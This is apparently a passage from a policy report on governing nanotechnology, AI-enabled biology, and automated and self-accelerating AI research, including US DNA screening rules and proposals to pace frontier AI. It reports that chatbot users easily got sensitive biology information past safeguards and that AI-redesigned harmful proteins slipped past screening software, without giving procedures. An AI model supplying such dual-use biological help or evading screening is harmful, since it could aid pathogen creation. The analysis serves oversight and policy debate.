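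The absence of a backlash is just as hard to explain. In 2006 about 100 Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. The manufacturer withdrew it, and tests found that it contained no nanoparticles. In 2010 AOL News ran a series claiming that nanoparticles could cause disease and death and that the government was doing little about it. *Settling into the midstream* (Bosso 2016) recounts that the series alarmed the industry's promoters but got little public notice. Officials replied that the risk was "essentially theoretical" and had to be balanced against jobs and growth, an argument regulators had also heard about pesticides in 1947. The public paid so little attention to the series that it probably did not need a safety programme to reassure it.

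Bosso argues that rules came slowly because nanomaterials entered a system of laws, court rulings and habits that was already about forty years old. Companies, campaigners and officials could not agree on how to change it, and Bosso expected no fundamental reform without a crisis. The record since 2016 mostly supports this view. The EU added duties to an existing law, EPA used a power it had held since 1976, and the Commission abandoned its larger revision.

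The early research on nanotubes probably prevented some harm, while the broader reporting duties have produced few clear benefits so far. The judgment on nanotubes could still change, because cancers caused by asbestos usually appear 20 to 50 years after exposure. Factories began making nanotubes in large quantities only in the 2000s, so if early workers breathed in too many, most of the resulting cancers would not have appeared yet.

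## AI-enabled biology

The NBIC report of 2002 predicted that biology and computing would merge, and that prediction has largely come true. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from the order of its building blocks. David Baker of the University of Washington received the other half for designing proteins that do not exist in nature. The same combination of fields could also help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. Knowledge and tools that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends are called dual use.

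Dirk Helbing and Marcello Ienca (2024) argue that separate rules for each domain stop working once technologies merge. This is partly right for AI and biology. The United States has new rules for buying synthetic DNA and for risky experiments, and the EU has rules for the largest general AI models, but neither covers most AI models built specifically for biology.

### What each kind of AI adds

A biological design tool is an AI model, trained on biological data, that predicts or designs molecules, genes or organisms. Proteins show why such tools are useful. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The order of the amino acids determines how the chain folds and what it does. A chain of only 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible orders, or about 10¹³⁰, so nobody can find a useful protein by trying them all. A design tool learns from known proteins which chains are likely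 to fold and work. A scientist can ask it for a protein that sticks to a particular toxin, then make and test a few dozen of its suggestions.

Other tools work on DNA directly. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA by predicting the next letter, much as a chatbot learns by predicting the next word.

General chatbots contain less information about any one protein than design tools do, but they help with far more of the work. They explain papers, plan experiments, write code and suggest why a procedure failed. In 2023 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued that the two could affect misuse differently, with chatbots letting more people do what experts already can and design tools extending what experts can do. The distinction is weakening because chatbots can now operate design tools for their users.

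### Evidence of benefit

The best evidence comes from laboratories and clinics. In January 2025 Baker's group and its collaborators reported in *Nature* that they had designed small proteins to block toxins from cobras and related snakes. Of the mice given a lethal dose of toxin and treated with these proteins, 80 to 100 per cent survived, depending on the toxin, protein and dose. Antivenom comes from the blood of immunised animals, so a designed protein could be cheaper and easier to store, but nobody has yet shown that one works in people.

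Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, has gone further. The company used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. In a trial published in June 2025, doctors in China randomly assigned 71 people with a fatal scarring disease of the lungs to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. In the highest-dose group, the volume of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while in the placebo group it fell by 20. Each group had fewer than 20 patients and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped, so the result is promising but not conclusive.

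In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported the first working virus genomes designed by AI. The viruses infect only bacteria, and a combination of them overcame bacterial strains that had become resistant to the natural version. Doctors could eventually use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The work also shows how quickly expert judgements can become outdated. Six months earlier, the US National Academies had concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that no existing tool could design a new virus from scratch. The researchers started from a known virus with one of the smallest genomes in nature, so their result does not strictly contradict that conclusion. But it came sooner than most readers of the report would have expected.

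### How much chatbots help beginners

Two studies published in February 2026 seem to contradict each other. Both tested chatbots from about the middle of 2025.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on difficult biology problems that could be solved at a computer. Ten people without a science background alternated between using chatbots and using only the internet. Another 47, with science backgrounds and some programming experience, were each given just one of these two options. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

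The comparison with experts favours the beginners, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use chatbots. A few participants also found some of the questions online. Neither problem is likely to explain the fourfold difference between the two groups of beginners. The chatbots alone often did better than the people using them, so the users were not getting all the help the chatbots could give. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the companies' safeguards.

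The other study took place in a real laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four levels. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people, most of them undergraduates, to work on five tasks with or without chatbots for eight weeks. The tasks stood in for the stages of making a virus. Participants had equipment and supplies but no instructor, and had to work out for themselves which materials to request. The chatbots' misuse filters were switched off.

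Only 4 of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6 per cent) who had only the internet. In the chatbot group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The chatbots often gave wrong answers in another task, choosing pieces of DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

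With only nine successes in all, the trial gave a very imprecise estimate of the effect on the core tasks. The ratio between the groups was 0.79, but the confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so a chatbot could plausibly cut success to about a quarter or more than double it. Hong and colleagues also used a statistical model to combine results from all the tasks. They estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with a chatbot, but the range was again wide, from 0.74 to 2.62.

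The two results are compatible. Chatbots had made it much easier to know what to do, but had helped less with doing it by hand. The laboratory trial is the better guide to what a beginner could have made in the summer of 2025, but a poor guide to the end of 2026. Models have improved a great deal since that summer, and bad advice about DNA is the kind of weakness that tends to disappear in newer models. Repeating the trial every year would be worth the considerable cost.

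### Risks that only the combination creates

Some of the dangers of AI-enabled biology are old, and the European expert group of 2004 would have called them inherited risks. A laboratory worker can catch an infection from a sample even if the laboratory doesn't use AI, and a chatbot can give bad medical advice without any biologist's involvement. Biosafety committees know how to deal with the first kind of risk, and AI developers know how to deal with the second.

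Synthesis screening is the clearest case where the combination of technologies matters. DNA makers check who is ordering and use software to compare each order with known sequences of concern. This works as long as a dangerous protein has a sequence similar to one already listed, but a design tool can propose proteins that do a similar job with different sequences. The problem arises even when the design tool and the screening software both work as intended.

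In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their collaborators found that some of the screening software in use failed to recognise redesigned versions of harmful proteins. The team told the software's makers privately, helped them correct it, and delayed publication until they had done so. The corrected software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The team tested the designs only on computers, so the study did not establish whether any of the redesigned proteins would be harmful. The journal agreed that a non-profit body would hold the sensitive data and release it only to researchers it had vetted.

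Google DeepMind has tried a different remedy, SynthID Bio. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function, so that a DNA manufacturer could tell where a design came from. The mark could help honest designers show that they are acting in good faith, but it would not identify designs from tools whose developers leave it out.

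In the other combined risk, which the two studies measured, a chatbot supplies knowledge and a mail-order company supplies DNA. The National Academies thought that making and testing a pathogen remained the main obstacle, since a design can't harm anyone until it is made. Governments therefore have good reason to concentrate on the point where a design becomes a physical object.

### American rules for buying DNA

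Nucleic acid screening began with companies. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private groups wrote screening software in the following years, and the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a screening framework, which the White House released as OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). It went further than the 2010 guidance by telling agencies to make their grant recipients buy synthetic nucleic acids only from companies that screen.

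President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 but kept the idea of screening. In May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which called for a stronger screening framework within 90 days. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which was not itself binding, warned that AI could open new ways to make harmful pathogens. Its biosecurity section proposed enforceable screening for federally funded institutions, a way for DNA makers to share information about suspicious customers, and government testing of advanced AI models for biological risks.

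The new screening policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main terms:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers, send orders above a minimum length to an approved screener, and keep records for at least eight years.
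- New benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the standards and tests the screeners, including by posing as a malicious customer.
- Violations can cost an institution its funding at once and bar it from new funding for up to five years.

The main improvement is that the government now checks suppliers, which largely vouched for themselves under the 2024 framework. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that NIST verifies the screeners and the health department keeps a public list of approved suppliers. The requirements are being phased in and take full effect only in October 2027, so as of December 2026 most of the screening under the policy is not yet compulsory.

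The policy's largest gap is that it covers only purchases made with federal money. A private company or individual may buy from any supplier. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everybody, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) also doubt that NIST will have enough money. Drew Endy of Stanford, who welcomed the policy as real progress, said NIST had a great deal to do in a short time without guaranteed funding. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

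Congress could close the first gap by extending screening beyond federally funded buyers, as bipartisan bills in the Senate (S. 3741) and House (H.R. 10197) would do. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for a law, as did leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies have a commercial interest in a law, because it would stop competitors from undercutting those that already pay for screening, but that doesn't make their support less useful.

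Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, names regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules for their own benefit, as one of the risks. Hopkins also thinks that screening could spread abroad through economic incentives rather than diplomacy, because foreign DNA makers would have to meet American standards to sell to American customers.

### American rules for risky research

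The same executive order required a new policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread. That policy was also late. In September 2025, Reason (2025) reported missed deadlines and signs that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was still funding risky work on viruses.

The United States Government (2026) finally published its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* in July 2026. Agencies may not fund research that meets the policy's definition of high-risk. If a project might meet it, the scientist and a university committee must assess the risks and benefits, and a single national body must then review the proposal. The ban covers work to create mirror organisms, the subject of the EU ethics advice mentioned earlier. Institutions that break the rules face the same five-year exclusion as under the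 screening policy.

The policy mostly exempts computational work. Scientists may develop biological design tools, and even use them to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country or organisation on a government list is involved. Otherwise, the rules apply once somebody proposes to make a designed agent. This is a sensible threshold because it protects a large amount of harmless computational work, but it also means that nobody has to review a design tool before its developer posts it online for anyone to download.

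To cover that gap, the White House science office is to convene a group of officials to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) calls it an oversight body, but the policy assigns it only monitoring. The NBIC report recommended much the same in 2002, calling for somebody to monitor developments without stating what powers they would have.

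Implementation has also been slow. The national review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' guidance by 17 November, although another passage of the policy gives agencies until January. In July, NIH told scientists in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects previously flagged as potentially dangerous would stay on hold until NIH had its own rules. Some had already been waiting for about a year.

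### Europe, Britain and the companies

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that explains how to do this. Developers who sign it must examine whether a model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, as it was with the nanotechnology code of 2008, but this code is tied to a law that can be enforced with fines. Most of the large American developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta refused.

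In December 2025 the Commission also proposed a European Biotech Act. One of its many provisions would require companies that sell synthetic DNA of concern in the EU to screen orders and customers, regardless of who funds the research. That is broader than the American policy, but it is still a proposal. In October 2024 Britain published voluntary screening guidance that asks DNA makers to check orders and buyers to use makers that do.

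AI companies have set thresholds for biological capability and promised stronger safeguards once a model may have reached them. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third safety level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to produce biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues note that the decision was based partly on Anthropic's own trial with beginners, although trials of this kind had involved only about 8 to 10 people. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July.

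These thresholds were the first rules triggered by what a model can do rather than by its size, and the companies applied them before anyone had proved harm. That made them closer to anticipatory governance than anything a government had in force at the time. But each company writes its own threshold, runs most of its own tests and can revise the policy when it likes.

| Measure | Who has duties under it | What backs it |
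|---|---|---|
| US synthesis screening policy (2026) | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, in stages to October 2027 | Executive policy; loss of funding |
| US high-risk research policy (2026) | The same recipients, and the agencies that fund them | Executive policy; loss of funding |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Statute; fines |
| Proposed EU Biotech Act | Nobody yet; sellers of synthetic DNA if it passes | None until adopted |
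| British screening guidance (2024) | Nobody | Voluntary |
| Company capability thresholds | The company that wrote them | Company policy |

### Why computing thresholds miss small models

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and *D* is the number of units of training data. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA:

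6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

One of the largest biological models of 2025 used less than a quarter of the training computation set as the EU's threshold. Many useful design tools are far smaller. Training a tool with 100 million parameters on 100 billion units of data would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/160,000 of the threshold.

A large general model needs so much computing because it learns languages, history, law and programming as well as biology. A specialised model learns only one subject, and its ability there depends heavily on the quality of its data. Total computing is therefore a fair measure of how broad a model is, but a poor guide to how dangerous a narrow one might be. REACH's one-tonne threshold fails for fine powders in a similar way.

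A lower threshold for biology would help only partly. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³. Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of about 20. The smaller tool in the example would still have fallen below it, and a threshold low enough to cover that tool would also have covered many harmless university projects.

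European law leaves out biological models for other reasons too. The Commission's guidelines apply the term "general-purpose" mainly to models that generate language, or images or video from text, whereas Evo 2 generates DNA. The AI Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

Computing thresholds are still useful because a developer knows before training starts how much computation a model will use, and the models above the threshold include the chatbots that most help beginners. For design tools, regulators would do better to ask what a model can do or what data it learned from. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats biological data as a separate subject for governance, alongside general models and biological tools. Assessing a model's capabilities or training data takes more expertise than counting operations, and few agencies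 have it.

### Who does the work that earlier programmes planned

Foresight is better for AI in biology than it was for nanotechnology. The National Academies studied the subject before any disaster, whereas their research council had set AI aside as speculative in 2006. Academic groups run trials, companies test their models before release, and the White House has promised a monitoring group. But nobody has a standing duty to combine the findings. The July policy requires a review only every four years, yet between early 2025 and early 2026 researchers went from doubting that AI could design a virus to measuring how well beginners could carry out the laboratory work.

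The public has had a much smaller role. NIH held six regional listening sessions on biosafety, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) then invited comments on a draft policy until 19 October 2026. The draft would extend NIH's rules from genetically engineered material to all biohazards in the laboratories NIH funds. The public is being consulted on a document that officials can still change, an opportunity the citizens' forum of 2008 never had. But the consultation is about laboratory safety, and people who wanted to discuss what AI should do in biology would have had to raise that themselves. The July policy only "encouraged" universities to put local residents on the committees that review dangerous work.

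Public debate is also harder here than it was for nanotechnology, because some of the facts are dangerous to publish. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes one goal of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, as making bad actors unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. The goal is plainly right, but it means a citizens' panel could not examine the weak points in the system it was judging. A panel could still discuss who should pay for screening, how much privacy customers should give up and which benefits deserve public money.

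The main outsiders inside laboratories are biosafety committees. They have more power than the STIR project's social scientists, who could only ask questions, but their role is narrower. They judge whether an experiment is safe, and nobody expects them to ask what it is for. NIH (2026) proposes that universities assure it in writing every four years that they comply, and list committee members on their websites. Neither the committees nor these proposals cover teams that work only on computers.

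Such teams sometimes make the choices that STIR was meant to encourage. The developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and checked that the model then performed poorly on them. This is a good example of midstream modulation, a safety decision made during research, and no regulator required it. The safeguard is fragile, however, because others can modify an openly available model after its release.

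Research on the social side of AI in biology has no reserved share of any budget and few researchers. The field has no counterpart to the ELSI programme. *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology* (Undheim, 2024) reviews 169 peer-reviewed papers, of which 114 came from science and engineering journals and only 9 from the social sciences and humanities. Most of the American duties rest on executive policy, which a later president can replace as easily as Trump replaced Biden's framework. According to the July policy itself, only further legislation could stop dangerous research that receives no federal money.

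### Lighter or stricter rules

Those who want lighter rules can point out that the benefits are already visible and that the best laboratory trial found no significant effect on whether beginners finished the core work. Rules also burden people who pose no danger. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts warn that the limits on gain-of-function research could leave countries less prepared for outbreaks. Even some supporters of tighter control found the July policy too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). A scientist who cannot tell whether a project is "potential" gain-of-function research may abandon it.

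Screening is also only one defence. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, another expert 王 quotes, thinks it is necessary but wants more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness. These would help against natural outbreaks too, so the money would not be wasted if fears about AI turned out to be exaggerated.

The case for stricter rules begins with the size of the possible harm. One success could be enough to cause a pandemic, so a trial in which 95 per cent of beginners failed is reassuring only about the typical beginner, and the chatbots it tested are now more than a year out of date. Voluntary screening also puts careful companies at a disadvantage. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that screening must become compulsory and the technology must improve, and warns that separate state laws, such as one proposed in California, would be easy to get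 around. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds a business case.

The arguments for lighter rules are strongest against broad limits on research and on AI models, where a mistake could block a vaccine or a treatment. They are much weaker against screening DNA orders. If screening worked as its supporters intend, most legitimate customers would hardly notice it, and Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 include keeping DNA cheap and easy for them to buy. A government that found the checks too strict could relax them within months. Collingridge preferred decisions like this, whose mistakes are easy to correct. Releasing a powerful design tool for anyone to download is hard to correct because nobody can recall the copies, and at present the developer alone decides whether to do it.

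## Automated science

In AI-enabled biology, people still ask most of the questions and do most of the experiments. In some laboratories, software now chooses what to test and robots do the manual work. "Automated science" can mean any of four things:

- A self-driving laboratory is one where software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the results decide the next choice.
- A remote laboratory, often called a cloud laboratory, runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. The customer can be a person or a program.
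- An AI research agent reads papers, proposes explanations, analyses data and writes up the results, often without any laboratory.
- AI that speeds up AI research helps to design and train new models, which may then do the same job better.

### What the machines have done so far

In 2023, the builders of the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described the compounds as new. The robots had mixed and heated the powders competently, but outside chemists who re-examined the data concluded in 2024 that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, partly because its software had misread X-ray measurements.

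Research agents have had the same weakness. Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in November 2025, reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code in a typical run. Scientists who checked a sample of its statements judged 79 per cent of them accurate, but only 58 per cent of those that interpreted the findings. Today's models are much better, so the error rate has probably fallen. Journals still find errors of interpretation the hardest to catch, because reviewers usually see a well-written paper but not the thousands of steps behind it.

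Emerald Cloud Lab in California has sold remote experiments since the mid-2010s, and in 2025 NSF offered up to $100 million for a network of laboratories that researchers could program from a distance. A small college could then use equipment it could not afford to buy. But researchers who work remotely have no colleague at the next bench who might ask what an experiment is for. The federal rules on buying DNA do not directly apply to a customer who hires a remote laboratory for other work.

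### One loop, step by step

In February 2026 OpenAI published a project in which its GPT-5 model directed a remote laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. The goal was to make protein more cheaply without living cells. Chemists can extract a cell's protein-making machinery and mix it with DNA, salts and a source of energy. The ingredients affect one another, so it is hard to find the best recipe by changing one at a time. Each round of the project had four steps:

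1. GPT-5 designed a batch of recipes, each a list of ingredients and amounts.
2. A separate program rejected any recipe that the robots could not physically carry out.
3. The robots mixed the rest in small wells on plastic plates and measured how much of a glowing test protein each one produced.
4. GPT-5 received the measurements, worked out which ingredients had helped, and designed the next batch.

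Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The protein's cost fell to $422 a gram, 40 per cent below the best published figure of $698. People still prepared and loaded the ingredients and improved the laboratory procedures. OpenAI and Ginkgo reported these results themselves, and both had products to promote. They tested only one protein, which is easy to make and measure, and the same recipe might work poorly for a medicine.

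Many self-driving laboratories choose experiments with a simpler method, Bayesian optimisation. The software predicts a yield for each possible recipe, along with a margin of uncertainty, and one common rule is to test the recipe with the highest total of the two. Suppose it predicts 60 units from recipe A, give or take 5, and 50 units from recipe B, give or take 20. The scores are 65 and 70, so it tests B, which has a lower predicted yield but could turn out much better. If B yields only 45, the software lowers its predictions for B and similar recipes, and A scores higher in the next round. An inspector with the data could recalculate that choice exactly. GPT-5's choices are harder to audit, because the inspector has only the model's own explanation of them.

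### Three public programmes

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform, where AI agents can test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges, and published 26 in February 2026. The department also had 240 days to review which laboratories could run AI-directed experiments. The mission's stated aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

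The order's safeguards are about security, and include vetting users, protecting data and complying with export controls. An annual report must cover the platform's operation, scientific results and partnerships with companies. The order does not require research on social effects or give the public any part in choosing the challenges. The nanotechnology Act of 2003 at least required such research and some public discussion. The review of robotic laboratories must consider what operating standards they need, which could include safety rules for AI-directed experiments.

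The EU's programme is the Resource for AI Science in Europe, or RAISE, which began as a pilot in the same month with €107 million from Horizon Europe. Its aims include research on safe and secure AI. Projects it funds go through the EU's usual ethics checks. The Commission also has voluntary guidelines on generative AI in research, under which scientists remain responsible for what they publish and should disclose substantial use of AI.

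Britain also published its AI for Science Strategy that November, with up to £137 million and a first mission to speed up drug development. Separately, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency chose 12 teams to build "AI scientists" and gave each about £500,000. Britain comes closest to paying for social research, because its Metascience Unit, which studies how research works, funds fellowships on what AI is doing to science. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but does not inspect laboratories. None of the three programmes set up a citizens' panel.

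### AI research that speeds itself up

AI companies can automate much of their own research without robots, because most of the work is writing and running code. The most detailed outside study of this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

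METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence it could publish was Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many tests of ability. These had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

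METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life".

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to supply two thirds, they have to improve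 2.5 times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for methods to improve 2 to 3 times faster, which would take 4 to 9 times the labour. She raises the labour estimate to about 10 times because researchers would use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

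That agreement is weaker than it looks. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The square root is also an assumption. If labour matters more than experiments, the researchers need a smaller boost to produce the same result.

The estimate changed some forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A few months earlier, the member who expected it soonest had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

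The public cannot check the most important parts of METR's study. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers can still debate the index, but they have to take the 80 per cent figure largely on trust. Partway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined.

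Even so, the study compared Anthropic's progress with a threshold in the company's safety policy, which is AI-driven progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected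 from future models.

The nanotechnology Act's duty to integrate social research "insofar as possible" could never have led to such an argument, because nobody could say when an agency had failed to meet it. But a numerical threshold depends on good measurement, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR publication, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

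### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary, as Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

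- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
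- The government could block the training or use of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. States would remain free to go further in most areas, and a company that complied could still be liable for harm it caused.

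Anthropic also took some steps on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though work on safety and security can continue. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

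Several critics think these steps are far too small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delay each step would cause. The table gives the medians.

| Step | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14 days, if it keeps to them throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

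In the model, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. These figures are very uncertain, and they come from forecasters who want a much longer pause. The comparison between the steps is probably more reliable than the numbers, because a wait that applies to every new AI model slows each round of improvement, while a delay to one training run happens only once.

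In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is harsher. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days.

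The main disagreement is over how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and notes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A wait of 60 to 90 days fits within that lead. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead, so the United States would have to reach an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful practice will be enough. That seems a fair criticism, although nobody on the other side can show how many years would be enough either.

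Lifland would also prefer a limit on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because people could argue endlessly about whether a model is safe enough. Computing power is a poor guide to the danger of a small biological tool, but it is a better basis for regulating AI research, which depends on experiments that use a great deal of it. A limit would therefore directly slow the research.

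Other critics object to who is making the proposals. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), citing Axios, says that the White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Rules confined to the frontier would burden Anthropic and its largest rivals first, which counts against that charge. But they would also make it more expensive for a newcomer to catch up, so the charge has some merit.

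The writer Dave Karpf accepts that competition makes the risks worse but does not trust the industry to restrain itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observes that Amodei's concern did not lead Anthropic to postpone its stock market listing. Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies to bank supervisors. Karpf answers that supervisors influence banks only because the government can impose serious penalties. That was a strong objection to the voluntary arrangement of September. The November plan would meet part of it by letting the government block a model, but Congress has not passed such a law.

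### What the older mechanisms would do here

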